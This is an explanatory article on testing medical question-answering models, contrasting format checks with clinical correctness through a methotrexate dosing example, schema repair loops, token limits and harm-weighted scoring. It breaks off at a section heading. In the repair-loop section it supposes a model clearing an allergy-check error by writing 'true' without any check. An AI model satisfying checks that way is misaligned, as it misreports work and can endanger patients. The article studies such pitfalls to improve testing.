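# Testing medical question-answering models: response-format checks and clinical correctness

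## What medical models write and what a test can check

A medical question-answering model is a large language model, either general-purpose or adapted to medicine, that takes a health question or part of a patient's record and writes text in reply. Hospitals, companies and researchers test these models before anyone relies on them. Some tests compare the medical content of an answer with what competent clinicians would accept. Many others are format checks, which ignore medical content and test only the form of the output. They check that the call to the model succeeded and returned non-empty text.

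The difference hardly matters on a multiple-choice exam, because a program can compare the letter the model picked with the answer key. But a free-text task may have no single correct output, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. A clinical-style generation task is one whose output is free text or an order of the kind a clinician writes. Four types are common.

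The most familiar output of a medical model is a reply to a patient, such as an answer to someone who asks whether to take a new tablet with food. To advise a clinician, a model usually also needs the patient's record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real cases in which a primary care doctor sent a question to a specialist through the record system. One of the graded judgments is how to handle blood thinners in a patient with low-risk atrial fibrillation. Models also write visit notes, which record what happened and what comes next, such as "Three weeks of knee pain, no injury, mild swelling. Plan: X-ray, review in two weeks."

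When a model places a medical order, it writes data instead of prose. MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with 300 tasks written by two internal-medicine physicians, includes such orders. *Medmarks* (2026) describes tasks in which the model may have to calculate a potassium replacement dose and then send a correctly structured request. The requests follow FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health records between computer systems.

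### One question and five answers

Suppose a patient asks how to take methotrexate 15 mg for rheumatoid arthritis. Methotrexate suppresses the immune system, and for this disease it should be taken once a week. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (September 2020), the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, tells prescribers to warn patients not to take it daily and that taking it more than once a week can be fatal. *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors*, from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, gives 10 to 15 mg as the normal weekly dose and warns that taking this amount every day causes severe, sometimes fatal poisoning. A patient who took 15 mg daily would take 105 mg a week, seven times the intended dose.

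People also make this mistake without a model. *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* reports 22 deaths linked with the drug, seven of them with documented daily dosing. *Even Low-Dose Methotrexate Can Cause Harm or Death If Taken Daily* (2024) describes an elderly woman whose doctor prescribed 15 mg weekly but whose pharmacy label read 15 mg daily. She followed the label and spent several weeks in hospital. In December 2025, the UK pharmacy regulator was still writing to pharmacists about a "once daily" label, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed*. The usual explanation is that most people are used to taking medicines every day.

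Some cancer regimens, however, do call for daily methotrexate, as MHRA's guidance also notes. A test that treated every mention of daily methotrexate as an error would therefore be wrong about some cancer patients. Clinical correctness has to mean that competent clinicians would accept the answer's content *for that patient*.

Here are five things a model might send back to the patient with arthritis.

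| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Take 15 mg once a week, on the same day each week. Never take it daily: an overdose can kill. If you take too much, or get a fever, sore throat, mouth ulcers or shortness of breath, get medical help at once." |
| "Daily" answer | "Take 15 mg once a day, at the same time each day. If you take too much, or get a fever, sore throat, mouth ulcers or shortness of breath, get medical help at once." |
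| Answer without warnings | "Take 15 mg once a week, on the same day each week." |
| Bare referral | "Please ask your doctor or pharmacist how to take this medicine." |
| Empty string | (no characters at all) |

The "daily" answer contains an error of commission, because it states or recommends something wrong or harmful. The answer without warnings contains an error of omission, because it leaves out something the patient needed. The errors also differ in severity, which is the harm an error could do if someone acted on the answer. Anyone who follows the "daily" answer takes a dangerous overdose within days, whereas the missing warnings hurt only a patient who later takes too much or falls ill and does not recognise why.

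The bare referral is harder to classify. Nothing in it is false, and a patient who rings the pharmacist will probably be fine. But it omits everything the patient asked for, and a patient who doesn't ring may take a tablet a day out of habit. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026), an error analysis of ten models tested in 2024, puts stock refusals in the same "unanswered" category as meaningless output. Omissions were the largest category, at 4,723 of 11,909 errors, and format mismatch made up 1,307.

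### From prompt to verdict

A basic automated test sends a patient's question to the model over the internet and inspects the reply. The software receives an HTTP status code, where 200 means the request succeeded, and a structured response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows a sample response for Claude models, which contains an identifier, a list of content blocks with the text inside, a count of the tokens (word fragments) used, and a stop reason. The stop reason "end_turn" means the model finished on its own.

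The whole test can fit in three lines. Each "assert" makes the test fail if the statement after it is false.

```
response = ask_model("How should I take methotrexate 15 mg for rheumatoid arthritis?")
assert response.status == 200
assert isinstance(response.text, str)
```

All five outputs pass. Each one arrived with a success status and each one is a string, including the string with nothing in it.

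The empty string is a realistic case, because Anthropic documents responses that have no content but still carry the stop reason "end_turn". Its sample code for handling responses also substitutes an empty string when it finds no text block, so a program that copies this pattern passes along a valid string of length zero.

Real tests are often a little stricter. LangChain, a software library for connecting programs to language models, supplies a standard test that "should pass for all integrations". The code, which Supermodel's *test_invoke()* reproduces, sends the word "Hello" and checks that the result exists, that it is a message from the model, that its text is a string and that its content is not empty. Run on the methotrexate question, those checks would catch the empty string and pass the other four. They suit the test's purpose, which is to show that a connection works, but a pass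 is not evidence that an answer is medically correct.

Checking the stop reason catches failures that the status code doesn't show. Anthropic's service returns status 200 both for a refusal and for an answer that hits the length limit, and only the stop reason distinguishes them from a normal answer. If the correct answer is cut off after its first sentence, the remaining text is identical to the answer without warnings. A test that reads the stop reason will detect the cut, but it won't detect the missing warnings if the model ended its answer there without being cut off. OpenAI reports incomplete answers in a separate field, with reasons such as the output limit or a content filter. In a forum report, *Responses API* (2026), a developer describes models that used the whole output limit on internal reasoning and returned blank text with the status "incomplete".

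Shallow assertions also occur outside medicine. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found that quality checks in 157 open-source agent projects mostly cover basic functionality and limits on risky actions. But ordinary code often has a known right output, so its tests can go further. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that only 15% to 20% of assertions in tests written by coding agents were basic ones, such as checking a type or that a result exists. Someone testing replies to patients first has to create an equivalent of that known output.

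### The ladder of checks

It helps to put the possible checks in order, from those that any program can run to those that need patients.

| Check | Question it answers | What happens to the five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call succeeded | Did the service process the request without an error? | All pass |
| 2. Text returned | Is the result a string? | All pass |
| 3. Not empty | Is there anything to read? | The empty string fails |
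| 4. Fits a schema | Are the required fields there, with permitted types and values? | Applies to structured output; a daily order can pass |
| 5. Medical code exists | Does the code stand for a real drug, test or diagnosis? | Applies to structured output; a daily order can pass |
| 6. Matches a reference | Does the content agree with an answer known to be good? | Depends on the method; word counts can miss "daily" |
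| 7. Supported by the source record | Does each statement trace back to the patient's record? | "Daily" fails, if the record is right |
| 8. Clinically right | Would competent clinicians accept this for this patient? | Only the correct answer clearly passes |
| 9. Helps the person who uses it | Does the reader understand it, act on it and do better? | Unknown until people try it |

A schema specifies the fields, types and permitted values that a structured output must have. A methotrexate order in Interop'Santé's *Guide d'implémentation du médicament*, a draft French guide to FHIR, shows how little a schema can guarantee. The order is for 20 mg, with a frequency of 1, a period of 1, the period unit "wk" for week, and Tuesday as the day. Changing "wk" to "d" and deleting Tuesday turns this into an order for 20 mg every day. Both units are permitted values in *UnitsOfTime*, from HL7, the organisation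 that publishes FHIR, so the altered unit is as valid as the original.

A schema can even exclude the right answer. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested three small models against a schema but did not measure clinical correctness. The schema permits seven frequencies: one, two, three or four times a day, every four hours, every six hours, and as needed. It therefore accepts a dangerous daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis but not the correct weekly one. It also requires two safety flags, for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening, to be "true", and a model meets that requirement just by writing "true". A clinically correct output can also fail on form, because the validator rejects "BD", a common international abbreviation for twice daily, and accepts "BID".

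Some tests of orders check even less while the model is working. When a model sends an order in MedAgentBench, the environment confirms only that the request parses as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and then reports success without passing the order on. A separate grader scores the order afterwards. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent requests directly to the record server and found that it rejects orders sent to one of the addresses the models had used, even though the environment had reported success to the models.

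A medical code can have the right format and still not exist. Shen's validator compares a diagnosis code with a pattern of letters and digits but does not look it up. The French methotrexate order contains a drug code in a plausible format from a placeholder system whose name begins with "Bogus". A validator with access to a full terminology can catch invented codes, but it would accept a real code for the wrong drug. Even for conformance to the standard, which does not include whether the dose is right, HL7 calls all its validation methods incomplete and names human inspection as the final arbiter.

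The sixth check needs a reference answer, meaning an answer or source record to compare outputs with. This comparison is easy to do badly. "Take 15 mg once a week" shares five of its six words with "Take 15 mg once a day", which is a different dose, but only "mg" with "Six 2.5 mg tablets together every Tuesday", which is the same weekly dose. McKinney and colleagues note that word-overlap scores can penalise a correct paraphrase, and that newer scores that compare meaning can still miss negations and numbers. Errors in these account for much of the danger in a prescription.

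Checking an answer against the patient's record removes the need for a reference answer, but it can't catch errors in the record itself. Swissmedic describes a patient for whom a hospital had prescribed methotrexate 20 mg once a day instead of once a week after surgery, and the hospital's records listed the daily dose. A model that summarised those records accurately would have repeated the overdose and passed the check. A strict checker would also flag the correct answer's warning about mouth ulcers if the record contained only the prescription, because nothing in the record would support it.

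To decide whether an answer is clinically correct, evaluators usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. The criteria usually carry points. A rubric for the methotrexate question might give points for "once a week", for the danger of daily use and for the signs of overdose, and subtract points for any instruction to take the drug daily. The grader can be a physician or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Liu and colleagues use a program to check orders in the record system for the required drug, dose and frequency, and an LLM judge to mark reasoning and notes as pass, partial or fail.

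Even an answer that earns every point may not help the person who reads it. McKinney and colleagues point to randomised trials to test this, such as trials comparing physicians who use a model with physicians who don't. In the methotrexate case, one misread word could cause the failure. *Even Low-Dose Methotrexate Can Cause Harm or Death If Taken Daily* advises patients not to choose Monday for their weekly dose, because someone could misread "Monday" as "morning". "Take 15 mg every Monday" would satisfy any sensible rubric, but a patient who misread it this way would take the drug every day.

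## Running format checks and reading a pass

The most basic checks take almost no effort to run, and they catch real failures. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, twice each, and had to exclude two other models. The provider hosting Gemma 4 31B rejected all 284 calls, and 67 of the 284 replies from Qwen 3.8 27B were empty. A tester who scored the rejected calls as wrong answers would have reported that Gemma got every question wrong, although it never received any of them.

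Format checks also protect the software that reads the reply next. Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, had five small models turn fictional doctors' notes into JSON records with diagnosis codes for billing. Llama 3.2 left out several commas in two of its replies, which made the JSON unreadable to a program. A format check can stop such a reply before it makes the billing system fail.

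### Empty and unfinished replies

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 60 clinical scenarios, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per output. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 outputs, and 85 of those used the full limit. All 86 would pass a test that checks only whether the result is a string.

The model may have spent all its tokens on internal reasoning in the 85 empty outputs, leaving none for the answer. The analysis software labelled these outputs "content-filtered" because they contained no text and had used more than 100 tokens. Gringras can't confirm the cause because nobody recorded the stop reason for each reply, which would probably have identified it.

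The blanks also depended on who was asking. Of the 220 outputs to questions in a physician's words, 73 were blank, while none of the 220 were blank when a patient asked about the same kind of case. When a physician asked about a patient rationing insulin, nine of the ten outputs were blank, and Gringras judged the tenth clinically excellent. Someone who tried only the patient's wording would have concluded that the model always answers. A scorer that counts only dangerous statements would also treat a blank as harmless. IatroBench scores omissions too, and it gave blanks its worst omission score.

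Checking only that a response contains text also misses truncated answers. In an earlier run of the same benchmark, a psychiatrist asks how to taper a patient off the sedative alprazolam with ten days of tablets left. Four of the five answers from Claude Opus 4.6 stopped mid-sentence at the 2,048-token limit. All four pass the check, which can't show whether the reader lost a closing remark or the end of the tapering schedule.

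A better version of the three-line test from the methotrexate example therefore checks that the reply is non-empty *and* finished:

```
assert response.status == 200
assert response.text.strip() != ""
assert response.stop_reason == "end_turn"
```

The "strip" command removes spaces and line breaks, so a reply containing only those also fails. The last line uses Claude's stop reason, and other services need their own equivalent. The "daily" methotrexate answer still passes if the model finished writing it.

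When many replies end without an answer, the token limit is often too low for the task. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology diagnosis, allowed reasoning models 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B ran out before answering in 34.7% of its responses and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in 23.0%, while the other six affected models did so in at most 5.7%. The testers then forced an answer for the unfinished responses, and only one of 14,623 still had none. This lets the unfinished responses count toward accuracy, but a patient whose reply hit the same limit would have seen no answer.

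Token limits also need to be set separately for each task. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long patient histories, a 120-token limit cut off 86% to 88% of replies from two models on one task in the worst configuration, while four other tasks had almost no truncation. Garg and Sagtani (2026) found in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* that a 512-token limit truncated 57% of responses to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They recommend limits that truncate fewer than 5% of responses.

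A higher output limit doesn't help a model that keeps repeating itself, however. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) reports that endless repetition caused most failures to find a structured object in the output. A tester should read a few of the truncated replies before raising the limit.

### What a repair loop repairs

Some systems reject a badly formed output and send it back to the model with a list of its errors. Shen's schema study measured how well this works with three small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B). Each model received 320 invented clinical scenarios from ten specialties, along with the schema and two correctly formatted examples. On the first attempt, 854 of the 960 outputs (89.0%) fit the schema.

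The validator checks that each required field is present, has a value of the right type, and fits any list, pattern or range in the schema. If a field fails, the software sends the model its previous output, the names of the faulty fields and the rules they broke, and prompts it for a corrected version. It does this at most three times.

After repair, 950 outputs (99.0%) fit the schema. Llama improved the most, from 85.9% to 98.4%, while Gemma rose from 89.4% to 99.1% and Qwen from 91.6% to 99.4%. Most repairs succeeded on the first try, and none succeeded on the third. The whole procedure averaged only 1.11 to 1.20 model calls per scenario.

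It worked so well because a model can correct most of these errors from the error message alone. Of the 106 outputs that failed at first, 102 had a value outside a permitted list or a code in the wrong pattern. For example, models wrote "qd" for "QD", or "CPT_74140" where the billing system requires the bare procedure code 74140.

The format check doesn't contain the right diagnosis or dose. The repair prompt includes an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy, but no step tests whether the original answer was accurate or stayed accurate after correction. Shen says that the study did not assess clinical correctness and that an invented code in the right pattern would pass. No clinicians reviewed the scenarios, which Shen designed only to test compliance.

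The loop could even make an output worse. A model that had accurately entered "false" in the allergy-checking field would get an error message, and could clear it by changing the entry without checking anything. A correct order for weekly methotrexate would also fail, and to pass, the model would have to choose one of the seven permitted frequencies, perhaps "QD" (once a day). Both problems follow from the rules as written, but the study measured only compliance, so it is unknown how often they occurred, if at all.

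Output can still contain errors when its format is correct. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that turns clinical notes into FHIR records and includes a validator and a repair stage. In a small sample of 20 notes, its developers found 42 errors by hand. Only three were schema violations, so a validator that checked only the schema would have missed the other 39: 17 omitted items, 12 wrong codes, eight wrong relations and two invented items.

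Testers can also prevent malformed output by blocking every token that would break the schema while the model writes. Hartnett and colleagues switched on such a setting after a first run in which only 3 of 25 outputs had the right diagnosis codes. All the compatible models then produced valid JSON, but the codes were no better. The later run also added worked examples to the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the setting's effect. In one sample output, for a woman with a facial bruise and acute kidney injury after a fall, DeepSeek-R1 8B gave the codes as "I", "E" and "A", which is a valid list of strings.

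Enforcing a response format can make very small models less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models of up to three billion parameters on simple non-medical tasks. In the main comparison, enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. On a calendar task, every output was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which in a dose field would be a sixfold overdose.

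One of Ray's small models became more accurate under enforcement, so the loss isn't universal, and there is little reason to expect it in a large model. But the losses Ray did find are a reason to score the content again whenever the output format changes. Ray kept accuracy at 91.5% on the calendar task by letting the model answer first and having a program reformat the answer afterwards.

### How much a pass is worth

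Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 50 harmful and 950 acceptable. Before any check, the odds that an answer is harmful are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio determines how much a pass should change those odds. It is the share of harmful answers that pass divided by the share of acceptable answers that pass.

```
odds of harm after a pass = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio
```

If a format check passes 99% of harmful answers and 99% of acceptable ones, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so the odds that an answer is harmful don't change. On average, 49.5 harmful and 940.5 acceptable answers pass, and 49.5 out of 990 is 5.0%, the same share as before the check. A check that passed half of each kind would also leave 5.0%, because the share depends only on the ratio of the pass rates.

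Checking an answer's content can work better than checking only its format. Suppose a content check rejects 80% of harmful answers and has a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable answers. The ratio of the harmful pass rate to the acceptable pass rate is then 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. With 50 harmful answers and 950 acceptable ones, 10 harmful and 902.5 acceptable answers pass, so about 1.1% of the answers that pass are harmful.

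A format check may fall between these cases, since some answers are harmful because they are incomplete. Suppose 10 of the 50 harmful answers lost a vital warning when they hit the length limit. Checking the stop reason would catch those 10. If the other format checks still reject 1% of the remaining answers, 4.0% of the passing answers are harmful.

| | Format check, form unrelated to harm | Format check that catches 10 cut-off answers | Check that reads the content |
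|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that pass | 49.5 of 50 | 39.6 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Acceptable answers that pass | 940.5 of 950 | 940.5 of 950 | 902.5 of 950 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Harmful share of passing answers | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The content check rejects 40 harmful answers and 47.5 acceptable ones, so more than half of its alarms are false, and someone has to review the rejected answers to find them. Its two rates are also much harder to measure than a pass rate, because the tester needs a set of answers whose faults they already know.

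In the worst case, passing the format check is evidence that an answer is harmful. For example, any order of methotrexate for arthritis that passes Shen's schema has the wrong frequency.

Pass rates are also a poor basis for choosing between models. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four models 300 restaurant orders each, some of which they should have refused or queried, for instance because of an allergy. With the schema enforced, all four produced 100% valid output, but they wrongly accepted orders in 0.0%, 8.3%, 14.3% and 41.7% of cases. The worst, Gemma-2-2B, accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. These were not medical tasks, but comparing the models by schema validity would not have separated the best from the worst.

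### Right answers that fail

Format checks can also reject valid notation, as when Shen's validator rejects "BD" for twice daily. One of the ten outputs that the loop never repaired used mg/kg/hour, an ordinary unit for a drug given by continuous infusion, but the schema allows only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". In this case, the problem seems to be the schema more than the model.

The most common harmless failure is probably the code fence. Models often put three backticks and the word "json" before a JSON record and three more backticks after it, because chat programs use these marks to display code. A strict JSON reader stops at the first backtick, but a program can remove the fence without any medical risk. In the first run by Hartnett and colleagues, DeepSeek and Phi added the fence consistently and Mistral never did.

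Some repairs are less safe. In Epstein's test, two replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5 each contained two JSON records, the second correcting the first. A program that took the first record would have scored the uncorrected answer. Epstein reported both replies as parse failures (replies the scoring software could not read) and left them out of the score.

Sometimes the expected format has no good place for the right answer. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* illustrates its "format mismatch" category with a task that involves sorting medical terms under nine headings. The model correctly listed fragile X syndrome as a disease, then added a new heading, "Gene", for the FMR-1 gene. The reference answer puts the mutation in that gene under "symptoms and signs". The model broke the format, but few clinicians would call its answer less accurate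 than the reference.

Such failures become a bigger problem when software turns them into accuracy scores. Epstein originally scored some free-text answers by exact match, which marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key read "entire_limb". Other models lost the point for typing a range with a longer dash. Epstein rewrote the affected questions with a fixed list of options and reran every model on them. On the nine questions rewritten in the main revision, cases in which a model failed both with and without being shown the relevant rule fell from 107 to 16. However, choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer, and the data can't separate that effect from the wording problem. Ignoring case, dashes, underscores and leading articles would have resolved only 25 of the 107 cases. Most of the rest were paraphrases that needed a human reader.

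Parsing can also make a model appear to have gained medical knowledge. If further training only teaches the model to put its answer letter where the program reads it, its score rises even though it has learned no medicine.

Small models tend to give more responses that can't be parsed than large ones. On MedQA, Garg and Sagtani could not extract a letter from 5.2% of the smallest model's responses, against 0.6% for the largest. They excluded these responses when calculating accuracy, which gave 42.9% for the smallest model and 83.3% for the largest. Counting them as wrong would give about 40.7% and 82.8%. Either method is acceptable, but a comparison between models has to use the same one throughout.

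Leaving out format failures is risky when they cluster in one condition. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines the effects of misleading information in prompts. The small model R1-14B gave no readable answer in 3.46% of runs overall, but in 6.40% when the prompt contained a bare hint naming a wrong option. GPT-5.4's overall rate was at most 0.02%. Dropping R1-14B's failures would remove a larger share of replies from the condition under study.

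A carelessly written parser can also pass wrong answers. The original scoring program for *MedAstra* (2026), a system that answers spoken medical questions, searched the grader's verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT". The developers changed the program to require an exact match, but nobody can recalculate an old score without the saved outputs. They also warn against programs that pick up a letter from the question or the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. This can happen with a truncated reply, which may discuss option B at length and end before the model chooses D.

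Before trusting any accuracy figure, someone should read samples of both the replies the parser rejected and those it accepted. Reading a few dozen of each would have revealed the "INCORRECT" bug quickly.

### Rules with clinical content

So far the rules have concerned form. A program can also enforce rules about medicine, such as a maximum dose, and these often sit in the same validator and produce the same kind of error message. The difference is that writing a clinical rule takes medical knowledge, and so does noticing when it is out of date. Here are four possible rules for an order of methotrexate 15 mg for arthritis, assuming limits that suit the disease:

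| Rule | What it depends on | Daily order | Weekly order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is a number | The data format | Passes | Passes |
| The frequency is one of Shen's seven values | The data format | Passes | Fails |
| No single dose exceeds a set limit | The drug and the disease | Passes | Passes |
| The total over seven days stays under a set limit | The drug and the disease | Fails (105 mg) | Passes (15 mg) |

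Only the last rule does what a patient would want. A limit on the single dose misses the daily order because each dose is the right size. The weekly limit works only if the software has the patient's diagnosis, because some cancer regimens call for daily methotrexate. If the order doesn't include the diagnosis, the software has to look it up in the record or prompt for it.

A rule for a field with a clinical name may still check only the format. For example, requiring a field called "allergy checking" to read "true" is a format rule. A clinical rule would compare the drug with the patient's recorded allergies.

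Clinical rules also go out of date. One of Epstein's questions was how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The answer key gave a minimum of ten years, based on a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had reduced this to five years in 2020. Both versions also require treatment until at least age 21. Nineteen of 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key. A hospital validator using the same outdated rule would have rejected correct advice.

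Outputs that break the two kinds of rule should also be handled differently. A program can safely change "BD" to "BID" or remove a code fence. For safety-critical fields, Li recommends stopping the transaction and asking for clarification instead of repairing the output automatically. In a hospital, an order with no allergy check should go to a person or to software that can perform the check. If it went back to the model with a demand for the word "true", the model could fill in the field without any check being done.

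### Reporting the result

A format result should start with the number of calls and account for all of them: how many got no reply, how many replies were blank or unfinished, how many the software could not read, and how many fit the schema. Epstein does most of this, and also shows that counting Claude Fable 5's unreadable answers as wrong would lower its accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0%. If a system repairs its outputs, the report should give the figures before and after repair, along with the length limit and the number of attempts allowed.

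Ray recommends reporting schema validity separately from accuracy, along with the share of outputs that are valid but wrong. A single "pass rate" doesn't show that share, which in Ray's main comparison rose from 49.5% to 88.9% while validity reached 100%. If nobody assessed the content, evaluators should state this next to the format result, so that readers who look only at the headline number see it.

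The choice of words matters too. "Validated" and "passed testing" invite a clinician to assume that someone checked the medicine. Shen is explicit about not having assessed clinical correctness, yet the conclusion still calls the models "clinically capable", which the study didn't test. A summary of the same results that a hospital could not misread might run as follows:

Three models produced 960 outputs, of which 854 fit the schema at the first attempt and 950 fit after up to three repairs. The schema checks required fields, data types, permitted values, ranges and code patterns, but not whether a code exists. The allergy and interaction fields are "true" in every passing output because the schema allows no other value. Nobody assessed whether any output was clinically correct.

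## Deciding which clinical errors the test must catch

To check an answer's content, a tester needs a list of errors to look for, and "unsafe" is too vague to be on it. One physician might call a methotrexate answer unsafe because the dose is wrong, and another because it leaves out what to do after an overdose. The tester can make the word usable by specifying, for each possible error, who will act on the answer, what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and whether anyone would notice in time.

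Here is a short list for methotrexate 15 mg for arthritis. The severities are illustrative, and a clinical panel would have to confirm them.

| What the output does | Who acts on it | What could happen | Severity | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to take it daily | Patient | Overdose within days | Death | Only if the patient mentions it to a professional |
| Orders it daily in the record system | Pharmacist, then patient | The same overdose | Death | The pharmacist should |
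| Recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim alongside it | Prescriber | Dangerous fall in blood counts | Death | Prescribing software may show an alert |
| Recommends the usual dose despite failing kidneys | Prescriber | The drug builds up in the body | Death | Only someone who looks at the kidney tests |
| Leaves out the warnings | Patient | Late treatment of an overdose or side effect | Moderate to severe | Probably nobody |
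| Only refers the patient elsewhere | Patient | The patient guesses, perhaps daily | Depends on access to a pharmacist | The patient sees that the question is unanswered |
| Tells a cancer patient on a daily regimen to take it weekly | Patient | Undertreated cancer | Severe | The cancer team, perhaps weeks later |

The last column can change the priorities. A daily order is as dangerous as a daily instruction, but a pharmacist sees the order first. Missing warnings do less harm on average but are much harder to spot, because patients don't know what the answer should have contained. The table includes the cancer row because a model could avoid the first error by always writing "weekly".

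### Agreeing on what "severe" means

Raters need a definition of each severity level before they start. One common set, from the World Health Organization, has five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used these classes to label wrong next steps that a doctor might suggest to a model. "Severe" meant symptoms that need life-saving or other major treatment and that shorten life or cause major lasting harm.

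Raters will still disagree, so the tester also needs a rule for settling disagreements. In that study, if two clinicians gave different labels, the more severe one counted. The NOHARM benchmark uses nearly the opposite rule. An error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe, and otherwise it drops a level. Both rules are defensible, since the first avoids missing a dangerous error and the second keeps one cautious rater from inflating the results. However, severe error rates measured under different rules are not comparable.

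### How NOHARM lists and rates errors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, drew up error lists for 100 cases. The figures below come from their 2026 revision. The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. From 4,356 consultations, physicians picked 149 candidates and changed details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties, after adding missing details or adjusting the recommendations in 61% of them. Each case also has ten variants with different details but the same correct advice. Every model scored lower on these 1,000 variants.

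To find out what could go wrong, the team had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician, with help from two models, merged the duplicates into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a particular dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, then rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

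The 1-to-9 scale covers both whether the action's benefit outweighs its harm and how much harm a wrong decision about it could do.

| Rating | Should the answer include the action? | Error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Yes | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Yes | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
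| 3 | No | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | No | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | No | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. That is good agreement, but three points is also the full distance from mild to severe. An action rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate under the unanimity rule, so one rater scoring it a point lower reduces its weight from 24 to 8.

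Wu and colleagues tried a grid of possible weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable leaderboard, but the resulting 24-to-1 ratio is not an estimate of how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. A hospital that wants to know how much harm to expect would need weights that reflect its own view of the consequences.

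### Scoring the methotrexate answers

A grading program built from language models matches the recommendations in each answer to the actions on the list. Three scores follow from the matches:

```
precision = weight of matched actions that are appropriate / weight of all matched actions
recall    = weight of appropriate actions covered / weight of all appropriate actions
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
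```

Precision falls when an answer recommends something harmful, and recall falls when it leaves out something the patient needed. F1 is high only if both are high. An action the answer only partly covers, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit.

Suppose a panel rated five actions for the patient with arthritis. It gave "take it once a week" a 9 (weight 24), "never take it daily" an 8 (weight 8), "get help after an overdose or if you have these symptoms" an 8 (weight 8), "use the same day each week" a 7 (weight 1), and "take it daily" a 1 (weight 24). The first four are appropriate, and their weights total 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 41.

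The answer without warnings covers the weekly dose and the advice on getting help the same day, and recommends nothing harmful. Its precision is 25/25 = 1, its recall is 25/41 = 0.61, and its F1 is 0.76. The "daily" answer covers only the advice on getting help and makes the fatal recommendation. Its precision is 8/(8 + 24) = 0.25 and its recall is 8/41 = 0.20.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
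|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer without warnings | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| "Daily" answer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Bare referral | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If every action had the same weight, the answer without warnings would score 0.67 and the "daily" answer 0.33, so the weights widen the gap between them. But the result depends heavily on the ratings. If the panel had rated both warnings 9 instead of 8, the answer without warnings would drop to 0.51 and the "daily" answer would rise to 0.40, because its advice on getting help would count for more.

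The bottom two rows are also in an odd order, with the bare referral below an answer that could kill the patient. The referral matches nothing on the list, so its F1 is 0 by the usual convention. NOHARM's other main figure, the share of cases with at least one severe error, doesn't distinguish the two answers, because both omit the weekly dose, which the panel rated 9. A tester should report errors of commission and omission separately to show which answer is dangerous.

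A list can also miss harmful errors. NOHARM's precision counts only recommendations that match a listed action, so a harmful recommendation that none of the eight models had suggested would not lower the score. For the methotrexate list, a pharmacist who has seen real dispensing errors would probably add some that no model proposed.

### What the models left out

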